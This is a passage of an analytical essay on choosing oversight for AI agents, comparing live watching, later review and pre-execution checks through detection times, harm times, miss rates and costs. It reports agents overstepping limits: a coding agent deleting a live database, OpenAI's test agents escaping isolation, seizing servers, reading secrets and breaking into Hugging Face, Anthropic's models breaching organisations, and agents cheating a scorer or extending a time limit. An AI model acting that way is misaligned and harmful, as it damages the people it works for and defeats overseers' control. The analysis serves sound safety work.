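The tutors found the work repetitive, "tiring" and "boring", and one stopped wanting to read any more. Near the end of the study, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose conversations by features such as length. Seven of the eight valued the control, and it made the task more interesting. However, a reviewer who picks the interesting conversations no longer has a random sample and may never see a mistake that occurs mainly in dull ones.

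The tutors also had no agreed standard for what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. Without a standard, nobody can say how many mistakes the tutors missed, and the study gives no estimate.

The tutors' feedback changed the assistant only once, in week nine, when the researchers told it to keep explanations short and give less away in its hints. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before students saw the changes. A fault that a tutor reported in the first week could therefore have gone uncorrected for eight weeks after it was detected.

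### What a later reviewer can see

Later review sometimes catches mistakes that live watching would miss. For example, an agent might convert a shop's prices from pounds to euros, tidy the product names, and then convert the prices again. Each step would look reasonable as it happened, but a reviewer who compared the finished list with yesterday's would see that every price was too high.

The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed gave agents prepared research tasks and examined the outputs and logs afterwards. To notice that an agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, they needed to see the steps of the calculation and to know that their field averages each fly's data separately before averaging the group. Running the same procedure on other recordings would probably have exposed the shortcut too.

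Misaligned data was harder to see. In another task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward at each moment of its walk. It calculated the leg's speed from video, smoothed out the noise, and counted the leg as swinging when it moved faster than a set speed. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to line them up with a second file that marked the walking periods.

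Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves video labels between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one frame. The program still runs without errors, and the resulting graph looks plausible.

The lead researcher's quick check was a graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if they don't alternate on the graph, something went wrong earlier. But they still alternate on the graph if the labels are off by one frame. To find that error, a reviewer has to compare individual labels with the video frames they describe, which requires the original data as well as the agent's output.

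Comparison also depends on a correct reference answer. If the reference is wrong, a reviewer may accept a mistaken result or reject a good one. Passi and Singh list a flawed reference among the causes of the failures that closer review revealed.

### How many defects reviewers find

For code, researchers have measured *p* directly by giving reviewers changes with known defects. The best result for an AI reviewer comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each one to the change that introduced it. Claude Opus 5 named 72% of the bugs in its five most important comments. Its reviews averaged about 10 minutes and $3 each. A model from five months earlier found 48%.

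Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before accepting the change, and the other half came to light later. Opus 5 found 80% of the first half and 64% of the second, so it could have stopped many bugs that the original reviewers missed. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the AI together would catch 82%. People caught 50% of the bugs only because of how the researchers built the collection, so that figure is little evidence of how good human reviewers are.

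Other tests give lower figures:

| Test | Best AI reviewer | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: bugs from open-source projects | Claude Opus 5 | 72% |
| Shen and colleagues: wrong changes that had passed the usual tests | Claude Opus 5.5 | 55% |
| CR-Bench-v2: bugs from open-source projects | GPT-5-mini, reviewing its own comments | 34% |

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older or smaller models, some of which had only one attempt at reading the change. All four models found more defects when asked to criticise and revise their own reviews. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that sees mostly useful comments could easily overestimate how many defects a tool catches.

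Shen and colleagues set a harder task, because ordinary tests had already removed the easier mistakes. Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes at a high effort setting and 67% at a low one. Some of the accepted changes may have been good enough, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour the stricter test checked.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, AI reviewers did worse when a change was large or the bug was not visible in the changed lines. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private code collections at one company, where reviewers more often needed background knowledge. All these rates leave out defects that nobody has found.

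Evidence on human reviewers is more limited. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 39% of hidden defects. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Telling them whether a person or an AI had written the code made no clear difference. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, and all but one had accepted code with a subtle bug.

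### How long defects survive

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of the agents' changes they followed received a confirmed fix within 30 days, and half of those fixes came in the first week. The typical defect may last longer than a week, because the one-week figure, like dwell time, covers only defects that somebody found, and here only those fixed within a month.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used automatic code checkers to find problems that AI assistants had introduced into more than 6,000 projects, then checked whether each problem was still there in the latest version. About 23% of the problems remained. The share was 21% for problems less than three months old and 23% for those more than nine months old. The two age groups contain different problems, but the similar shares suggest that many problems either disappear early or stay for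 a long time.

Most of these problems (89%) only made the code harder to maintain, and some would never do any damage. Individual cases show how much the times vary:

| Problem | Time until the fix |
|---|---|
| Program silently ignored errors when loading a file | Hours |
| Unused variable | 1 day |
| Missing constant that made a test program crash | More than 3 weeks |
| Undefined variable that crashed one function | 42 days |
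| Web request that could wait forever for a reply | Still there after more than a year |

The crash that lasted 42 days happened only when somebody used that function, like the checkout bug that waits for a foreign address.

Studies disagree on whether agents leave more defects than people do. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix compared with people's changes in the same projects. Kraishan found that projects undid 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's changes and 14.5% of Devin's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company did not make disproportionately more fixes in the two weeks after submitting AI-written changes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) also found no evidence that agents' code needs more defect fixes.

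### Reviews that find nothing

Later review can't catch a mistake if nobody reviews the work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by an AI. People may not review agents' work any less than they review each other's. In projects with pull requests from both, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of people's. These shares include comments as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so they overstate how often a person checked the work closely.

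Missing records can make a careful review useless. If a company reviews its agents' work every 30 days but keeps logs for 14, the logs for the first 16 days are gone before the review. The logs also need enough detail to reveal a mistake. Passi and Singh recount how an automated research system from Sakana AI ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A reviewer could miss this in a report of the results, but a record of every file change would show it.

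A reviewer who saves reading time by relying on the agent's own summary may miss a mistake, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. Passi and Singh warn that agents' explanations of their actions can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice, and consider them a poor substitute for reliable records. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers can be misled too, in some cases trusting a false description of a change or a false comment in the code.

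A reviewer can still use a summary to decide where to look. If the shop's agent reports that it updated twelve prices, the reviewer can compare the whole price list with the previous day's and count the differences.

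## Choosing an oversight regime from the two times

Someone watching an agent may stop a mistake within minutes, while a reviewer may need hours or days. If the agent's owner also knows roughly how soon each action could do harm, they can choose how to check it.

### Three bands

The rule depends on when the harm would come:

| When the harm comes | Oversight regime |
|---|---|
| Before a watcher could stop it | Pre-execution check, or no permission to take the action |
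| After a watcher could stop it, but before a reviewer could | Live watching |
| After a reviewer could have found and repaired the mistake | Unattended, with later review |

Watching an agent live is worthwhile only when the watcher can step in before the harm occurs and a later review would come too late.

The shop's watcher needed 20 minutes to notice and correct the wrong price list. Its daily review takes place at 17:00, so a mistake made just afterwards waits 24 hours, plus 15 minutes for the correction. The middle band therefore runs from 20 minutes to 24 hours and 15 minutes. Applied to the shop's earlier list of actions, the rule gives:

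| Action | Time to harm | Oversight regime |
|---|---|---|
| Email customers | Seconds | Pre-execution check |
| Change the price list | 2 hours | Live watching |
| Edit a draft product page | 15 hours | Live watching |
| Issue a refund | 1 day | Live watching |
| Delete product photos | 13 days | Unattended |

Refunds fall into the middle band by only 15 minutes, which doesn't justify watching an agent all day. A second review at 08:00 would cover the draft page before a colleague publishes it at 09:00, and it would cut the longest wait for a refund to about 15 hours. Someone would then need to watch the agent only when it changes the price list. The rule works best when the owner applies it to each action separately, because one agent can have actions in all three bands.

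In practice, people seem to avoid the middle band. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unless something prompted them to. The researchers suspect this is related to how the developers assigned tasks. Code that waits for review before release also probably belongs in the slowest band.

### Where a watcher becomes too slow

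Raftari's test compares the shortest observed time to harm with the alert and stop delays, and it has to cover several agents running at once. If a consequential action fails the test, the system must pause before the action takes effect, which amounts to a pre-execution check.

The watcher's workload can move an action from one band to another. Someone who rotates among 60 agents, spending 20 seconds on each, may take 20 minutes to get back to the one that made a mistake. If understanding the mistake takes four more minutes and correcting it takes 15, the total is 39 minutes. That is too slow to stop a mistake that does harm after half an hour, although someone watching a single agent could stop it.

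Chemical engineers use a similar rule to decide whether a plant can count an operator's response as an independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard against accidents that doesn't depend on the others. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, add up the time the operator needs to detect a problem, decide what to do and do it. If the total exceeds the time allowed, expert judgement isn't enough to justify relying on the operator. The plant can look for better evidence, make the response faster, redesign the process or install automatic protection that reacts sooner.

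As a safety factor, their rule usually allows the operator no more than half the time until the accident. That allowance should also exceed 10 minutes if the operator has to troubleshoot out in the plant, or 5 minutes in the control room. By the same standard, the shop's watcher would have one hour for the price list instead of two, which is still enough.

The engineers are much stricter in one respect, because they give an operator no credit for a response that requires diagnosing a new kind of fault. Many of an agent's mistakes are new to the person watching, so engineers at a chemical plant would probably not count that person as protection.

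### When the pre-execution check misses

In the fastest band, a pre-execution check has to catch the mistake because any later check would be too slow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about one in six early in a session, but about one in twenty after 50 or more prompts.

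The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, a company that requires a person to approve every action can't assume the person will stop the dangerous ones.

People may check better when they get fewer and larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. These figures don't show how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, since a user may just want something done differently. Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is more likely to work if they have few other requests to review.

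Removing the permission to send avoids the problem of missed mistakes while letting the shop's agent write emails. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that agents still need monitoring, because restrictions assume that someone has predicted the failure, while monitoring exists for failures that nobody predicted. The owner's list has the same limitation as restrictions, because an action left off it has no band.

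### From fixed times to probabilities

The three bands treat each time as a fixed number, so a margin of one minute counts as much as a margin of an hour. In the table of human error rates that Bridges and colleagues use, an error is ten times as likely when a person has barely adequate time, about two thirds of the expected time. An error is two to ten times less likely when the person has more than twice the expected time and more than 20 minutes.

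The times themselves also vary. Suppose that harm comes after *h* minutes on average, and that detection and response together take *r* minutes on average. If both follow an exponential distribution, then in each minute the harm has a chance of about 1/*h* of arriving and the correction a chance of about 1/*r*, however long both have already taken. The chance that the harm comes first is its share of the total:

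**chance that harm comes first = (1/*h*) / (1/*h* + 1/*r*) = *r*/(*h* + *r*)**

If harm takes an average of 60 minutes and a watcher takes an average of 5 minutes to detect the problem, the harm comes first in 5/65, or 7.7%, of cases. With a review that takes an average of 24 hours, the harm comes first in 1,440/1,500, or 96%.

With an average margin of 55 minutes, about one mistake in 13 therefore still does harm. Almost all of this risk comes from mistakes whose harm arrives unusually early. If the watcher always needed exactly 5 minutes, the chance of harm would still be 8%. If the harm always took exactly 60 minutes and only the watcher's time varied, the chance would be less than 1 in 100,000. This is a good reason to plan for the shortest time to harm, as Raftari recommends, and to spend money on delaying the earliest harm before spending it on a faster watcher.

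The exponential distribution poorly describes a review that happens at the same hour every day. But the formula for the checkout bug, which assumes scheduled reviews, also gives 96% for a daily review and an average of one demand per hour.

Watchers miss some mistakes entirely. Anthropic found a miss rate of 17% for its automatic pre-execution check on overeager actions. A person watching live may do better or worse, but with that figure the chance of harm becomes:

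**0.17 + 0.83 × 0.077 ≈ 23%**

Most of the remaining harm comes from mistakes that nobody recognises. If the watcher needed one minute instead of five, the chance of harm would fall only to 18%. Halving the miss rate would reduce it to 16%.

Later review needs a separate miss rate from live supervision, because a model that reviews finished runs well doesn't always supervise live ones well. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested language models in both roles on the same failed runs by agents in a simulated online shop. As a reviewer, a model saw the complete run, knew it had failed, and could replace one of the agent's actions. As a live supervisor, it saw each irreversible action just before it ran, without knowing how the run would end, and could step in once. The researchers then restored the shop to the moment of the intervention and let the agent continue.

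Their score was the share of continuations that succeeded, minus the share that succeeded when the agent repeated its original action, to discount cases in which the agent would have recovered by itself. Live supervisors also lost five points for each interruption, and they could interrupt needlessly because 25 successful runs were mixed in with the 62 failures.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best reviewers but the weakest of the five live supervisors, with a gap of 14.5 points between its two scores. A small open-weight model was one of the two best supervisors. A company that picks a monitor because it explains past failures well may therefore find that it prevents fewer failures than expected.

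### Adding the costs

The probabilities don't yet say whether watching is worth the money. For a mistake that does its damage all at once, the cost of a task is:

**cost per task = cost of oversight + mistake rate × chance that harm comes first × loss**

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, the loss is $2,000, watching costs $20 per task and review costs $2. With no misses, the totals are:

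- live watching: $20 + 0.01 × 0.077 × $2,000 = $21.54
- later review: $2 + 0.01 × 0.96 × $2,000 = $21.20

The review is 34 cents cheaper per task than watching, even though it comes too late 96% of the time. The shop has to pay to watch 100 tasks to protect the one that goes wrong, and at $20 each, that costs as much as the loss. If the watcher misses 17% of mistakes, watching costs $24.68 per task, and the review's cost advantage grows.

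However, the review isn't the cheapest choice either. Without any oversight, every mistake would do harm, at a cost of $20 per task. The $2 review prevents only 80 cents' worth of losses. The answer also changes quickly with the size of the loss:

| Loss per harmful mistake | Live watching | Later review | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20.77 | $11.60 | $10.00 |
| $2,000 | $21.54 | $21.20 | $20.00 |
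| $10,000 | $27.69 | $98.00 | $100.00 |

Watching is cheaper than review when the loss exceeds about $2,040, and cheaper than doing nothing when it exceeds about $2,170. At these prices, review is never the cheapest of the three, whatever the size of the loss. To become the cheapest, it would have to happen sooner or limit the harm after it has begun.

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to choose which stages of a long task to review. It models a task in which a person can review only some of the stages, each at its own cost. The best schedule minimises the cost of the reviews plus the loss from differences between the finished work and what the person wanted.

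Besides paying people to watch the agent, oversight can require a monitoring system, which Partnership on AI warns can cost about as much as running the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Recording every reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and other companies hold much of the data. They recommend monitoring each agent according to its risk, and say that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

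### Harm that grows with time

A late review is worth much more if the damage is still growing. The expected loss from a mistake is then:

**loss per mistake = loss per hour × dwell time in hours**

Suppose a wrong price costs the shop $40 for every hour it stays on the website. If nobody reviews the agent's work, a customer complains after ten days on average. The mistake rate and oversight costs are the same as before, and the review catches every mistake.

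| Oversight regime | Average dwell time | Loss per mistake | Cost per task, including oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live watching, no misses | 5 minutes | $3 | $20.03 |
| Later review | 24 hours | $960 | $11.60 |
| Neither | 10 days | $9,600 | $96.00 |
| Live watching, 17% missed | 41 hours | $1,635 | $36.35 |
| Live watching, 17% missed, plus later review | 4 hours | $166 | $23.66 |

The review always comes after the first wrong charge, so the three-band rule would exclude it, yet the review is the cheapest choice. Even if the watcher missed nothing, watching would be cheaper only if the wrong price cost more than about $75 an hour.

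Misses matter more here than in the earlier example because a mistake the watcher overlooks keeps costing money for ten days. Adding a later $2 review saves a net of almost $13 per task, so the review is usually worth keeping even when paying for live watching.

Raftari proposes a similar formula for the risk that an agent crosses a boundary it has no authorisation to cross:

**risk = probability of a crossing × expected impact × expected dwell time before containment**

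The probability depends on how the system is set up, including the agent's tools, the outside systems it can reach, and the quality of the monitoring. Because the formula multiplies its three factors, halving any of them halves the risk. A company that can't make its agent more reliable can still halve the risk by containing the agent's mistakes in half the time.

This works if the impact is a loss per hour, but not if the damage happens all at once. If an agent publishes a customer list and strangers copy it within a minute, containing the leak in one hour instead of two doesn't halve the harm.

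Multiplying the average loss per hour by the average dwell time can also understate the risk when the worst incidents last longest. Suppose half of all incidents cost $10 an hour and last one hour, and the other half cost $1,000 an hour and last 100 hours. Multiplying the averages gives about $25,500, but the true average loss is about $50,000. Raftari describes the model as a research specification, not a calibrated predictor, and it is better suited to comparing two designs than to predicting a loss in dollars.

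Raftari also uses the probability of a crossing to adjust oversight during a run. Warning signs such as repeated failure, new privileges or unexpected contact with outside systems raise the estimate. Above one threshold, the system pauses the agent for an independent review. Above a higher one, it blocks the action and stops all related runs. An agent could therefore start a task unattended but need review partway through. The operator has to set both thresholds in advance and test how many needless stops and missed incidents they cause.

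### Do stakes and reversibility make timing redundant?

Partnership on AI bases the need for real-time failure detection on three factors, and neither detection time nor response time is among them:

- *Stakes* are the seriousness of a failure. Handling sensitive financial data has high stakes, and scheduling a meeting has low ones.
- *Reversibility* is how easily somebody can correct or undo the failure.
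- *Affordances* are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has more of them than one that follows a fixed procedure.

It recommends stronger controls when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible or the agent has many ways to affect its environment. Because no single control catches everything, it also recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps.

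These factors arguably already contain everything the timing rule uses. Stakes correspond to the loss in the cost formula, affordances affect how often and how subtly the agent fails, and an irreversible action is one with a short time to harm. For an agent that can wire money with no way to recall it, the two approaches agree, and there is no need to measure the times.

Comparing time to detect with time to harm can lead to a different oversight regime than assessing stakes, reversibility and affordances when an action is reversible for only a limited time. Suppose two shops use the same agent to issue refunds through the same payment provider, which allows cancellation for one day. One shop reviews refunds every morning and evening, and the other reviews them on Fridays. The stakes, reversibility and affordances are the same for both, but only the first shop can leave its agent unattended,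 because it reviews every refund while there is still time to cancel it.

A finer scale of reversibility helps somewhat. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sorts actions into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible ones, and calls for more evidence and independent review before an action that is hard to repair. It also judges an undo by its consequences, since restoring a local file doesn't take back a release that others have downloaded. But a cancellation window could last ten minutes or ten days, so the shop can't tell from the category alone which reviews would happen before the window closes.

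Timing can't replace other factors, such as the stakes. A thank-you email with a misspelt name and an email containing the whole customer database both take effect in seconds. The timing rule alone would require a pre-execution check for both, and a reviewer who has to approve every thank-you note may be less alert when the database email arrives. The owner should first set aside harms too small to matter, then compare the times for the rest.

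### Rare catastrophes

The cost calculation uses an average loss, which can hide a rare disaster. An average of $2,000 per harmful mistake could mean that each one costs $2,000, or that 999 in 1,000 cost nothing and the other costs $2 million, which would bankrupt the shop. Both cases give the same totals, with the review 34 cents cheaper than watching.

If the shop runs 10,000 tasks a year and 1% contain a mistake, a potentially ruinous one occurs about once in ten years. The chance that it ruins the shop in a given year is:

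| Oversight regime | Chance of ruin per year |
|---|---|
| Later review | 9.2% |
| Live watching, 17% missed | 2.3% |
| Live watching, no misses | 0.8% |

The owner should first limit the chance of ruin, then compare costs only among the regimes that meet the limit. Similarly, for failures that threaten safety, Nowlan and Heap require a redesign if maintenance can't reduce the risk enough. If the owner accepts at most a 0.1% chance of ruin per year, even perfect recognition by the watcher isn't enough. The agent must lose the permission, or a pre-execution check must catch nearly all of these mistakes.

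The owner can't estimate the probability from experience, because ten years of records would contain about one such mistake. It is more practical to identify the actions that could ruin the business, however unlikely that seems, and restrict them.

### Guessed times

Owners can only estimate an agent's time to harm, and one who wants to avoid paying for a watcher can always overestimate it. A rough estimate is often good enough. A sent email does harm in seconds and a deleted photo in days, so being wrong by a factor of three wouldn't move either into another band. Accuracy matters more when an action is near a boundary, as the refund is. In that case, the owner can assume the stricter band or change the timing of the review.

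Response times can be measured. Bridges and colleagues describe timed drills at three chemical companies, in which an operator received a card describing an alarm and had to carry out the right response. Operators succeeded in all 98 drills, which covered 12 alarms. The average response time for each alarm was between 2.2 and 7 minutes, with 10 to 30 minutes available. Each drill took about 15 minutes, and a company could run the same kind of drill for stopping an agent and restoring its files.

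The drills left out detection, since the card told the operator that there was an alarm. Some alarms had only five drills. A team that fails one time in five would pass all five about a third of the time, so five successes don't show that the response is reliable.

Time to harm is harder to measure than time to detect. In a chemical plant, engineers can calculate it from the pressure, temperature and flow. No such equations predict when a customer will open an email or another program will copy a price, so estimates of time to harm will stay less certain for agents than for chemical plants.

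### Checks that fail together

The calculations assume that a mistake and a failure to catch it are independent. Two independent checks that each miss 17% of mistakes would together miss only 2.9%, but if both miss the same ones, the rate stays at 17%. Raftari warns that layers of defence offer little protection if they depend on the same service or credential, and says operators must measure failures that occur together. An owner could do so by giving both checks the same planted mistakes and counting how many both miss.

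Bridges and colleagues don't count an operator's response as protection if that operator caused the problem, because whatever led to the error, such as tiredness or a faulty instruction, may still be present. By that rule, an agent's check of its own work wouldn't count either.

A shared cause can also overload the people who respond. Suppose one person watches agents for 12 shops, and a bad update makes all 12 overwrite their price lists at 10:00. The watcher notices at 10:05 and needs 15 minutes to fix each list, so only seven are correct when the shops start using them at noon. If only one list had been overwritten, the watcher would have fixed it by 10:20, an hour and 40 minutes before the shop used it.

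The detection times in all these calculations come from honest mistakes. If an agent conceals some of its actions, those actions take longer to detect, so an owner who suspects concealment can't rely on the measured average.

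## What recorded incidents show about detection and damage times

The shop example is invented, so its times are exact. Companies rarely publish all three times for a real mistake, but three cases from 2026 come close. A coding agent deleted a company's database, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, and Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into several organisations months earlier.

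### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

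The deletion took place on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on X that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and the post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 18:14 UTC on 25 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Some reports give the date as Friday 25 April, but that day was a Saturday.

According to Tom's Hardware, the hosting company, Railway, initially indicated that it could recover neither the database nor the backups, but within days it had restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, confirms the recovery. It says that Railway keeps emergency copies at another site even for customers who have not set up backups, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Particle News says the recovered data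 came from the off-site copies, so usable copies existed throughout the outage, although PocketOS could not see them.

The often-quoted figure of 30 hours comes from the subtitle of Crane's post, which was published before the data came back, so the database was probably missing for longer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the disruption lasted over 30 hours and effectively halted some clients' business.

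Restoring the database did not undo that harm. Rental companies had to manage without their recent bookings while PocketOS's staff rebuilt what they could from payment receipts and emails. The harm probably began within minutes. Detection was probably quick too, because a missing live database is obvious. The mistake was damaging because the time to harm was so short, and the long response added to the damage.

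Nobody watching the agent could have stepped in within nine seconds. Only a measure already in place could have prevented the deletion, such as a pre-execution check that blocked it or an access key that didn't allow it. The agent had found a key that covered the whole Railway account, though Railway also offers keys limited to a single project or environment.

Railway responded by delaying deletion. Its dashboard already kept deleted data for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for both. The delay was in effect by the time of a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Railway told a customer who thought a deletion had failed that the data was still in its 48-hour window and that it had emailed a link for restoring it. The same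 mistake could still interrupt a service, but the owner could undo it if somebody noticed within 48 hours.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: warnings from late May

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, except for the time of the last action at Hugging Face, which comes from Hugging Face's own timeline as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

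| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission, and around this time a team at OpenAI notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects port scanning, a search for ways into other computers, and the run continues |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
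| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action at Hugging Face, which has cut off access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
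| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

How long OpenAI took to detect the problem depends on whose recognition counts as detection. A team saw the forbidden internet access at about the time it began. If that counts, OpenAI had about 45 days before its agents harmed Hugging Face but took 54 days to stop them, so its slow response allowed the harm.

The calculation changes if it starts with the second escape, on 8 July, and counts only the alert that led OpenAI to act. Time to harm was 3 days and 5 hours, time to detect was 11 days and 12 hours, and time to respond was 5 hours and 34 minutes. The margin was about minus eight and a half days, almost entirely because detection was slow.

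Neither starting point is obviously right. The two escapes were separate mistakes, since the agents in May were working on other tasks and OpenAI repaired the server between the escapes. But the May sighting did show that the isolation could fail.

### Seeing, understanding and stopping

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced the port scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route into the network. They still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The technical report gives no reason. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so a real alarm is easy to dismiss.

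A week later, the staff who handled the outage on 5 July found the compromised server, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. But the people leading the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. They restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

OpenAI staff started stopping the runs on 19 July, before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. They found the link the next day, when they contacted Hugging Face about credentials that the agents had collected and learned that it had already replaced two of them. But the first stop came five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents did harm in that time. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they were reading 956 secrets, such as access credentials, from an OpenAI store.

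OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. On 27 June, staff needed a reason to stop the run. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should shorten the response but also cause more needless stops. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

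OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would have left ample time, even allowing 30 minutes for a decision. But OpenAI is judging its own monitor on an incident it had already studied in detail. The warning might also have come too late for a customer of the cloud company Modal. Agents ran code in that customer's application on 9 July, almost two days before the Hugging Face breach.

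Concealment doesn't seem to explain the delay. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a large effort by the agents to alter records of their actions so that the test's automatic scorer would not notice their cheating. But OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

### The victim's clock

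*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that AI agents entered Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July, and that Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Two and a half days is much shorter than Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, but the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

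The weekend may have slowed the response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. Schwartau had warned about the same weekend gap.

Having a person approve every action would not have been practical. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment needed 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, approving all the actions would have taken about 161 hours, and the intrusion lasted only 108.

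An automatic pre-execution check might have worked. OpenAI offers customers a second model that reviews risky actions before they run, but did not use it in this test. OpenAI later tried it on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Even a daily review of the logs might have been enough, provided the reviewer had the authority to stop the test, since the agents were on the internet for three days before they got into Hugging Face.

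OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts agree on when the intrusion happened, so those dates are fairly reliable. There is less outside evidence about what OpenAI knew beforehand. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the May sighting or the response on 19 July.

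### Anthropic: a review that missed some of the logs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

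The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months or more. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, because, according to Anthropic, it overlooked a set of session records in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across these records in August while gathering material for METR, so the incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it in September.

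Repeating a review can catch mistakes that the reviewer overlooked, but not mistakes in logs that the review omitted. Suppose a review covers 80% of an agent's logs, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the mistakes in them. The first round finds 72% of all mistakes. If the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of recognising each mistake in every round, a second round raises the total to about 79%, but further rounds can never raise it above 80%. The remaining mistakes have no measurable time to detect until somebody finds the missing logs another way, as Anthropic's staff did.

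The missing logs made detection look faster than it was, just as undiscovered intrusions make dwell times look shorter than they are. After staff found the logs, Anthropic's longest known detection time rose from a little over three months to about seven.

Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This makes another missed case of this kind less likely, though the search would have missed any case that either stage failed to recognise.

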